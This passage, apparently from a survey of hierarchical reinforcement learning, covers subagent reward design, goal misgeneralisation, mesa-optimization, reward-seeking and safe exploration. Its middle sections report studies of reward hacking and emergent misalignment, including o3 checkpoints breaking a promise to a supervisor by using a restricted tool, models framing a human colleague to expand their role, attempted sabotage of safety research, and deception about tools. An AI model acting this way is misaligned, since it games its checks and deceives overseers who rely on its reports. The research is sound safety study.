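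### Writing rewards for both levels from instructions

People often care about how a robot does a job as well as whether it finishes, but the top-level reward may not reflect this. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn written instructions into reward code for both levels. The upper-level reward can depend on the previous subtask, and the lower-level reward on the current one. The system adds these rewards to the existing task and subtask rewards.

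A flat reward depends only on the state and the action, so it cannot express some instructions. For example, "pick up a different kind of object from last time" requires a record of the previous subtask, which the state may not contain.

Qian and colleagues used three simulated tasks:

- In a rescue task, the agent had to finish delivering one type of supply before starting another and avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies.
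- In a household task, it had to alternate between taking apples and eggs to a sink, and keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg.
- In a cooking task, it had to chop salad ingredients in a preferred order. The subagents were already fixed, so only the upper level received a new reward.

Each method that used a language model generated 24 candidate rewards per task. The table gives the share of trained policies that reached the highest possible combined score for the task and the instructions. All three methods used a two-level agent. The two columns with added rewards include only candidates whose policies completed the task.

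| Task | No added reward | Added flat reward | Added rewards for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Cooking | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

In the rescue and household tasks, none of the subagents trained only to complete subtasks fully followed the instructions about hazards or the stool. In the household task, the robot avoided the stool less well with a flat reward than with no added reward. The language model's code for the flat reward penalised closeness to the stool only when the robot picked up or put down an object.

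Thirty people then watched videos from the rescue and cooking tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. In the rescue task, agents trained with rewards for each level averaged 4.64 overall, compared with 3.46 for agents trained with flat rewards. For chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The two methods received similar ratings for avoiding hazards, perhaps because the state already shows whether the agent is carrying supplies.

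These results are good evidence that a subagent's reward can include human requirements without preventing it from finishing its subtask. But each experiment tested requirements that someone had written down beforehand. The new reward will still omit anything nobody thinks to mention, such as the plant beside the printer.

### Using hierarchy only in early training

Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, used a hierarchy to train a flat agent and then removed the hierarchy. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue a young kangaroo, but can also collect points by punching enemies in a corner. PPO, a standard flat algorithm, averaged 14,592 points without reaching the second floor.

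The method first trains separate subagents for subtasks such as climbing. A controlling agent then uses hand-written logical rules to choose between them, while a flat neural network learns alongside. A gating module combines the subagents' suggested actions with the network's own. Finally, the researchers discard the rules and subagents and train the network on the game's reward alone.

When the first stage was applied to three standard algorithms, all three agents reached the second floor in every test. Two also reached the fourth floor every time, and the PPO version did so in half the tests. After further training on the game's reward, the PPO version averaged 131,842 points in *Kangaroo*. In *Donkey Kong* it averaged 216,793, compared with 4,536 for ordinary PPO, though its scores varied widely. Pretraining brought no clear benefit in *Seaquest*.

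Hierarchy alone didn't prevent the problem. When a learned controlling agent replaced the hand-written logical rules, the system still collected points in the corner and never reached the third floor. The rules therefore seem to have done a good deal to prevent the problem, and people would have to write new ones for each game.

The final agent has no subagents whose goals could diverge. But the game's reward is still a proxy, and the final stage does not prevent the agent from returning to the corner. The floor tests took place before that stage, so the evidence that the agent kept climbing afterwards is its score, which was about nine times what ordinary PPO earned in the corner.

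### What a subagent gives up by carrying more of the goal

These designs suggest that putting more of the top-level goal into a subagent's reward leaves less room for the subagent's goals to diverge, but can make the reward harder to learn from and the resulting skill harder to reuse.

The claim about divergence is partly true by definition. Two identical rewards cannot diverge, and a mixed reward permits fewer harmful changes as the synthetic part gets smaller. But the experiments on these designs measured how well the whole system performed and did not test whether raising the subagent's score lowered the top-level score. When a mixed reward works better, it could be because it reduces divergence or because it gives a more informative signal.

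The evidence on whether subagents learn more slowly from the top-level goal is mixed. The crafting and NetHack results support the claim that they do, but the subagent in the purely feudal version of FeUdal Networks did better with more of the top-level reward. Rewards based on the controlling agent's value estimates can be both frequent and faithful to the top-level goal, but those estimates are poor early in training, when the subagent most needs guidance. The argument for reward hiding is also strongest then, so it may make sense to hide the goal at first and introduce it as the estimates improve.

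The argument about reuse is clearest for rewards based on value, because those values change when the goal moves. Dayan and Hinton's maze results fit this argument. But sharing the goal evidently doesn't prevent reuse when the new task resembles the old one. Option-critic adapted faster than flat agents when the goal moved, even though its subagents had learned entirely from the top-level reward. FeUdal Networks also transferred well to versions of the same games that required more frequent actions.

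A proper test would vary how much of the top-level goal the subagent's reward contains within one system, and measure both divergence and performance on new tasks. The experiments that varied α in FeUdal Networks come closest, but they measured only the final score on the game used for training.

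## Subagents that learn a goal other than the reward they were trained on

A subagent can learn the wrong goal even if its synthetic reward contains everything the controlling agent needs, as happened with the robot that followed a green exit sign into a cupboard. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward in the practice cases, and more than one goal can produce that behaviour.

In the standard demonstration, from 2022, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result and compares it with a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The agent's mistake is usually called goal misgeneralisation.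 In a new situation, the agent keeps its skill but applies it to a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The coin agent had no levels, but a subagent also learns from states, actions and a number, so it could make the same mistake.

### Why a system would contain parts that work against it

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the general problem "subsystem alignment", or keeping the parts of an agent from working against each other. They trace it to subgoals, pointers and search.

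Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. For example, an agent building a house can have a subagent work on the stairs. Demski and Garrabrant want that subagent to care about stairs as part of the house, rather than only about stairs. In a more serious example, an agent that wants to save the world starts a subagent whose only aim is to make money. The subagent may suggest plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

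If a house-building agent gave its stair-building subagent the whole goal, the subagent would have to work out how to build the house too, and the agent would save no work. Dayan and Hinton raised this objection to telling every subagent everything. So the subagent gets a pointer to the larger goal, such as a score. But it's hard to reward a subagent for doing X without also rewarding it for convincing the wider system that it is doing X. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable, its best move may be to fool the belief-forming part. They conclude that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own parts without a strong explanation of why it always can.

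Searching for subsystems makes this problem worse. Nobody knows how to write most useful subsystems by hand, so designers search a large space of candidates, usually by training a neural network. A rich enough space may contain candidates with their own objectives, and the search keeps such a candidate if its objective helps on the examples checked. The objective must also be easier to pursue than the original one, since otherwise the candidate would not simplify the task. For example, a search for a subsystem that makes pizza might find one whose objective is to knead dough.

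Demski and Garrabrant think alignment may not be that difficult for subsystems that people design completely, or for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. They worry more about subsystems found by search, partly because testing reveals little about a program nobody can read. Suppose a safe program prints only 1s, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length print 1s for a long time and then print a 0. The longest such delay grows with program length faster than any computable function, so no computable rule for setting the test time from the program's length will catch every unsafe program. This is a worst case over arbitrary programs, and trained networks may be far better behaved, but a long record of good behaviour still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

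### Subagents by design and by accident

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the usual vocabulary. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among possible systems is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. An optimizer, in their sense, searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without doing any search.

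If the trained network is an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose its outputs. Programmers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever training found that performed well. The *inner* alignment problem is getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and the *outer* alignment problem is choosing a base objective that fits what people want.

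A trained subagent's base objective is its synthetic reward. The subagent has a mesa-objective only if it searches in the sense just described. The term "learned goal" is broader and applies to the coin agent whether or not that agent plans.

Hubinger and colleagues warn against confusing mesa-optimizers with subagents. Designers deliberately build subagents into a hierarchical learning system and give each one its own reward and a defined job, so engineers can test or replace it separately. A mesa-optimizer is a whole network that training has turned into an optimizer without anyone planning it, and this can happen to an agent without subagents. It can also happen to a subagent. For example, a designer may build a subagent to leave rooms, and training may turn it into a planner whose objective is to reach green signs. The designer would then know that the subagent exists but not know its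 objective.

### The argument for competent pursuit of the wrong goal

These ideas combine into an argument that a subagent with a good reward can still do harm:

1. The trained subagent searches over plans for one that achieves some goal.
2. That goal is a heuristic that fitted the synthetic reward in practice.
3. In use, the subagent receives commands or meets situations in which the heuristic and the reward come apart.
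4. Its skill survives the change.

The subagent then competently pursues the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to the doors as intended, or it may go to the red objects every time. The researchers add in a footnote that it may also do neither and fail.

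Nothing in the argument says how often all four steps hold, and each has a serious objection.

### Planners and reflexes

Many sub-policies seem more like reflexes than plans, turning the current state into a motor command. Some, like the steeply discounting subagents in FeUdal Networks, give little weight to anything a hundred steps away. Hubinger and colleagues explain that training often produces such policies because developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it. It is therefore generally more efficient to do the optimising during training and leave the model with well-tuned heuristics.

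They sketch when this changes. Suppose that training can apply a total of P units of optimisation, and that the system will face N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Producing an agent that can do x units of search for itself uses up f(x) units, and the rest goes into tuning, spread evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If adding one unit of search takes 50 units of training away from tuning, each of N kinds of situation loses 50/N units of tuning and gains 1 unit of search. The loss is 5 units each with 10 kinds of situation, but only 0.05 with 1,000. In this example, adding search is a net gain when there are more than 50 kinds of situation.

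Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it implies that narrow tasks make planners less likely, and they suggest restricting tasks for that reason. A subagent that has to carry out any order in any building, or a language model that takes on whatever an orchestrator assigns it, is a much better candidate for a planner than a subagent that only opens doors.

A weaker form of the argument can hold without planning. A reflex that steers towards green signs also leads the robot into the cupboard. Planning makes the robot more resourceful, since a planner might move a trolley that blocked its way to the sign, while a reflex would leave the robot bumping against it. Without planning, the conclusion is only that the subagent goes wrong in fairly repetitive ways, which are easier to notice.

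### What reward leaves behind in an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained subagent should not be expected to want its synthetic reward, although textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward. The argument covers policy-gradient methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of the world to plan with. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at those moments concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never reinforced any computation aimed at it.

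Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as hard for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who set out to maximise it. Turner also argues that proofs that certain algorithms converge on a reward-maximising policy don't apply to real agents, which could not survive trying every action.

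Turner's argument supports the claim that a subagent's learned goal will usually differ from its reward, but it doesn't assume that the difference is a defect. A cleaning robot that pursues dry floors is better than one that pursues the critic's points, because it has no reason to hide a spill under a doormat. Turner would have designers worry less about finding a reward that is safe to maximise and more about which computations the reward strengthens.

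Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour seeking reward unless the reward matches task completion perfectly. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, thought the order of events mattered, because an agent whose first rewards all came from finished tasks might settle on finishing tasks as its goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a broader objection from the writer gwern, that reward *is* the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

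Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, have since tested something close to Christiano's prediction. They gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows how far the model follows the grader.

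The models were checkpoints saved during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's tendency to follow the grader also rose over training in 14 coding tests about style, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

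This result favours Christiano's view, at least for large language models. It doesn't fully refute Turner, because the measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. Turner had also said that starting from a pretrained language model would change matters in ways the essay hadn't analysed. The result gives a concrete example of the pointer problem for a hierarchy, because a subagent like the late checkpoint would do its job properly only while it believed that its critic rewarded doing so.

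### New situations and surviving skills

A designer can try to correct a green-sign habit by making practice more varied. If the designer removes some signs and hangs others over cupboards, reaching a sign and leaving the room earn different rewards, so training can separate the two goals. Hierarchy should help, because the situations that matter for leaving a room are easier to list than those that matter for cleaning an office. But the designer first has to think of varying the signs. Højmark and colleagues also point out that more varied practice may not remove a habit of following the grader. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on every case the designer adds.

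The subagent's skill also has a fair chance of breaking down before its goal matters, as happened in most of the failures that Rui and colleagues found in household robots. A robot that runs out of time harms a larger plan only by leaving its task unfinished.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a planner can adjust to a new situation at once because it works out its behaviour from its objective as it goes, whereas tuned heuristics need more training. The steps of the argument therefore tend to be true or false together. Subagents that search are the most likely to stay competent in new situations, and a narrow subtask makes search less likely.

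### Whether learning to cheat spreads

Some recent experiments deliberately use flawed rewards, training a language model on coding problems that it can pass by cheating, then checking whether it has learned anything worse than cheating. Broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training is called "emergent misalignment". In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found it in models that had learned to cheat on the company's own training tasks. The misbehaviour included attempts to sabotage safety research.

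*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. The researchers planted loopholes in programming-contest problems and told the models about them, either in the prompt or through made-up documents in earlier training. One test of wider misbehaviour gives the model a chance to expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The table shows some of the more misaligned models that were told in the prompt, and every model that learned to cheat from documents alone.

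| How the model learned of the loopholes | Model | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

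The models learned to cheat in most of the runs, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Two runs of the same model differed by 26 points on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, and that test accounted for most of the increase in overall misalignment after training on documents. The documents also raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain all of the misalignment.

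In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with wrong tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. In other runs, they added a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the training prompt. Those models also cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

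That comparison is probably the best evidence that a reward doesn't determine what a model learns from it. The tests were the same and both groups ended up cheating, but the models turned out differently because their prompts described the cheating differently. But Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models, so the effect may not be general.

Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same reassurance before the model learned to cheat, using about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this on every check, and it defended the view in debate. After learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's statements about its goals are evidently a poor guide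 to how further training will affect it.

Other results point to narrower effects. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Its cheating rate on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%. It took harmful actions slightly more often in a separate test, but flagrant misalignment stayed near zero. Versions that had first learned a written rule against gaming evaluations still learned to cheat at coding, but they cheated about half as often as the ordinary model on text tasks unlike the training ones.

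Cheating can also spread to other behaviour in milder forms. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that deception about tools rose as a version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on programming tests, but fell in an ordinary version. Højmark and colleagues applied their grader test to a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, built on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model can cheat without any thought of reward. It may simply have picked up the habit of marking difficult tests as skipped.

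So cheating sometimes spreads, and how much it spreads depends heavily on the model and on how it was introduced to the loopholes. Nearly all the training tasks involved code, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) lists whether cheating spreads beyond code as an open question.

### From single models to subagents

None of these models worked under a controlling agent, so the results apply to subagents only by inference. The inference is reasonable for a language model that writes code for an orchestrator and is rewarded when the tests pass, because its training would closely resemble these experiments. It is weak for a small network that opens doors. Jose and Stastny suspect that wider misbehaviour comes from a link between cheating and bad conduct that models learn from ordinary text. A door-opening network isn't trained on such text, so its misbehaviour may be limited to how it opens doors.

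Goal misgeneralisation carries over to subagents more easily, since it needs only a reward and a limited set of training cases. How often it happens in working hierarchies is unknown. A controlling agent might limit the damage by learning to stop calling a subagent that keeps pursuing the wrong goal, but only if the failure lowers the top-level reward.

In a hierarchy of language models, the controlling agent writes the subagent's prompt. A coding subagent could earn the same reward for the same shortcut whether it is told to "make the tests pass" or "fix the bug". But if the framing of a task affects what a model learns from training, the two commands might produce different subagents. The single-model experiments offer only indirect evidence for this possibility.

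## Exploration by subagents and mistakes that cannot be undone

Every learning agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know, and some of those actions do damage that no later behaviour can repair. If a cleaning robot has learned to head for the wrong sign, its designers can retrain it, but retraining won't undo the damage if the robot drives down the stairs.

### Why learning theory assumes that mistakes can be repaired

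Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an agent can guarantee when it knows almost nothing about its environment in advance. One standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it might be in, the difference between the value of its policy and the value of the best policy from the current moment on shrinks to zero over time.

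Meeting this standard takes a lot of exploration. A path that used to be a dead end may have opened since, and the agent may have to follow it a long way to find out. Leike argues that the agent must keep exploring forever, and each time for a whole "effective horizon", the number of steps after which the remaining discounted rewards are negligible. If γ is 0.99 and "negligible" means 1% of the total, the effective horizon is 459 steps.

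Regret is a stricter standard, because it compares the agent with one that followed the best policy from the start. Leike uses an example from Marcus Hutter to show that no agent can keep regret low in every environment. In the first of two environments, action α leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and action β leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it has chosen, and it can't undo the choice. Whichever action it picks, its regret after m steps is 0 in one environment and m in the other. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both.

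Hell is a trap, meaning a situation from which the agent cannot recover the value it has lost. An agent in hell still counts as asymptotically optimal, because every action there earns nothing and so none is better than the one it takes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider such standards unsuitable for high-stakes uses, because a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

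Leike's recoverability condition rules out traps. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the value lost through the bad start shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. In a recoverable environment with a suitable discount function, an asymptotically optimal agent's average regret per step also falls to zero.

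The condition is demanding when γ is fixed. If the robot always needs 50 steps to walk back from a wrong turn, it loses the same share of value however late it makes the mistake, so even this harmless corridor doesn't meet the condition. A horizon that grows over time solves that problem, but it doesn't help an agent that can never leave hell.

Leike ends with a dilemma for agents in environments with traps, in a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure, so an agent either gets caught or isn't asymptotically optimal.

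### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a stronger version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent can't rule out any environment that a computer could simulate. One such environment behaves exactly like the real world until the agent has jumped off the roof ten times, then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped after nine jumps would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. The same reasoning applies to all computable courses of action and any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying them all.

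Suppose a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent takes it, and the agent keeps getting chances to take it. The probability of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself.

Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities to be made unable to do so. They point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the capacity for self-destruction.

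The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Its conclusion holds for the existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. The conclusion is slightly weaker for agents that approach optimal performance only on average over time. They may still get chances to destroy themselves, but not regularly.

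The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, though it may miss something better. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

### Traps that a subagent's reward does not register

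These results concern single agents, except for a chapter in Leike's thesis on agents that learn to predict each other. Applying them to a hierarchy is an inference, which starts from the fact that whether a mistake can be undone depends on whose reward is counted.

Suppose a subagent is trying out faster ways to mop and empties its tank onto the floor. Water runs under a door and ruins an archive of paper records. The floor by the printer still dries before the time limit, so the subagent earns its synthetic reward of 1, and the damage doesn't prevent it from earning the same for the next spill. The loss to the top-level goal is permanent, even if a designer later corrects the reward or the controlling agent learns to give the order less often.

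Exploration in a hierarchy also tends to last longer. Amodei and colleagues warned that exploring by a coherent plan could do more harm than taking random actions. Suppose a staircase is 20 steps along a corridor. A robot that moves left or right at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it in its first 20 moves. If a controlling agent picks the end of the corridor as a random subgoal, a competent subagent gets there every time. Hierarchies are good at exploring because they can cover more of a building, but this also makes them more likely to reach hazards such as the stairs.

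Small risks add up across subagents too. Suppose 20 subagents each try 50 new actions, and each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of irreversible harm. The chance of at least one such harm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Each subagent has only about a 0.5% chance of causing harm, so a designer who assessed them one at a time might see little to worry about. The combined risk depends on whether the subagents act independently. If they are copies that try the same 50 actions, and the harm depends only on the action, the chance of any harm falls to about 0.5%, but all 20 may then take the harmful action.

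### Which level each safeguard belongs to

Plaut and colleagues group solutions to the heaven-and-hell problem into three types: assume that mistakes are recoverable, give the agent enough knowledge to avoid the bad ones, or let it ask for help. Most engineering safeguards supply knowledge, and in a hierarchy someone must decide which level gets it.

One safeguard is to let an agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. The check has to operate at the subagent's level, because a controlling agent may not choose again for three hundred steps. But drawing the region's boundary requires knowing the top-level goal, since emptying the robot's tank might be acceptable in a tiled kitchen and disastrous next to the archive. A designer could have an option end when the robot reaches the boundary, which returns control to the level above. This works only if the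 robot still has room to stop.

Another safeguard is a trusted policy that takes over in an emergency. In *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, a recovery policy replaces any proposed action that looks too risky or too unfamiliar. The policy learns from recordings of people remotely operating the robot to demonstrate recoveries from near-failures. Learning to recover by trial and error would mean experimenting where mistakes do damage. In a hierarchy, such a policy would have to intercept the subagent's actions before they reach the motors, and the subagent's synthetic reward should not influence it.

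Recovery policies can fail as well. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains them in simulation from randomised starting positions, and the one for its simulated "ant" robot was unreliable. The usual test also covers only positions the designer samples, while a learning agent can get into worse ones, such as lying face down. Even a policy that reliably gets a fallen robot back on its feet cannot repair damage to its surroundings, such as a flooded archive.

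Simulation has a similar gap. A subagent can fall down virtual stairs repeatedly without doing any damage, but a simulator built to teach mopping probably includes only a floor and a spill, not an archive. To find traps that matter only to the top-level goal, designers would need to simulate the whole job with all the subagents running.

The level above also has to divide up the risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) sets a small limit at each step on the chance that a backup policy will fail to return the system to safety. If the system starts where the backup policy can keep it safe, the risk for the whole run is at most the sum of these limits.

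If the total risk for the 20 subagents above is limited to 1%, each action can carry a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the risk in the example. A subagent can't work out this limit alone because it doesn't have information about how many others are exploring, so the controlling agent or a designer has to set each subagent's share of the total risk and pass it down with the subgoal.

### Safety at both levels in recent experiments

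*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) tested ITES, a system that applies constraints at both levels. In two mazes, a simulated four-legged robot gets a penalty of 1 for every step it spends too close to a wall. In a third task, a robot arm pushes an object to a target and gets a penalty while the object is in a hazardous area. Each task limits the total penalty per episode.

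The controlling agent picks a subgoal every 20 steps, and training penalises it for subgoals that a learned model rates as unsafe. Training also uses a second learned model to predict where the subagent's actions will lead, up to 19 steps ahead, and penalises the subagent for ending up somewhere unsafe. SafeDreamer, the comparison in the table, is a flat method that also plans with a learned model.

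| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | SafeDreamer success | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216.3 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer committed few safety violations in the C-shaped maze because the robot mostly stood still. Two other flat methods also stayed within the safety limit but never reached the target. A violation rate is therefore not very informative without the task score.

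When Gorbov and colleagues removed the subagent's safety training, safety costs in the C-shaped maze varied more, because the robot could break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal. Constraining the controlling agent reduced costs substantially. But when they judged subgoals only by whether the location was safe, the controlling agent could choose places behind obstacles that the subagent had trouble reaching. They fixed this by also estimating the cost of the rest of the episode.

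This is decent evidence for putting constraints at both levels, but the harm in these tasks is reversible. The limit in the C-shaped maze allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per 500-step episode. The standard deviation of ITES's cost there was 17.3, so some results may well have exceeded the limit. ITES also began with 30,000 random steps, partly to learn to recognize danger. That is fine for a robot that gets too close to walls, but it doesn't work if the first unsafe step causes harm that can't be undone.

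Preventing harm that must never happen requires a constraint that holds at every step. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) builds such constraints into each low-level skill, using a mathematical condition that keeps an agent within a set of safe states. The paper reports success and safety rates of at least 95% in simulated road networks where many vehicles had to cross paths.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, went further by using a lower level that does not learn. A learned policy gives each vehicle or drone a nearby position to aim for. A fixed controller works out how to move there, then adjusts the movement to keep the agent a required distance from its neighbours. That distance includes room for braking, which grows with the square of the closing speed.

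The table shows three of the six test environments. "Safe" is the share of agents that stayed safe for the entire run, and "success" is the share that also reached their goals.

| Environment | Simple controller: safe / success | With safety adjustment | With learned subgoals as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2% / 32.2% | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0% / 59.2% | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
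| LinearDrone | 74.4% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |

The fixed controller provides most of the safety, but most of the gain in success comes from the learned subgoals; on LidarBicycle, the safety adjustment alone slightly reduced success. Because the controller needs no training, it also protects the system while the upper level is still choosing bad subgoals, and violations stayed below 2% throughout training.

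Guo and colleagues prove that the agents never collide under certain assumptions, but the proof treats time as continuous. Real controllers act in discrete steps and track only some of their neighbours, which accounts for the remaining violations. For irreversible harm, even a 99.8% safety rate may be too low. If an agent has a 0.17% chance of a violation in each run, as in LidarSpread, it has about a 50% chance of at least one violation over 400 runs.

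The method also requires someone to express the danger as a formula, which is easy for the distance between two drones but much harder for everything a mop might ruin. Guo and colleagues say the method is less suited to jobs that involve handling or moving objects. In both their experiments and those on ITES, the designers had already specified the danger, so neither set tested a trap that would show up only in the top-level reward.

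### Asking before acting

When nobody can list the dangers in advance, an agent can ask a mentor who knows them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is of a kind that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the rate of questions can fall towards zero without the agent doing much worse than the mentor.

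Their 2025 work with Liévano-Karim extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. It assumes that what an agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, so the agent needs to ask for help only in unfamiliar situations. The guarantee can take effect very slowly, because the bound on regret after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Cutting the bound on average regret per step to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10.

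Cohen and colleagues tested a similar idea with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In a grid of 100 squares, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee explores only as safely as its mentor does, and it could still walk into a trap while following its own plan.

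Early in training, a controlling agent can't serve as its subagent's mentor, even though it is always available, because it hasn't yet learned which mistakes can't be undone. The subagent would have to direct its questions to a person or to a policy that people already trust.

The subagent also has to recognise when to ask. A spill beside the archive may look just like the hundreds it has mopped before, so a test for unfamiliar situations would not stop it from mopping. The level above would have to tell it what is behind the archive door.

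## Controlling agents and subagents that adapt to each other

A controlling agent can't direct its subagent to avoid flooding the archive until it has learned that flooding is harmful, and it has to learn this while the subagent is also changing. The results of a command depend on how well the subagent currently carries it out, and the subagent trains only on the commands it receives.

### Each level as part of the other's environment

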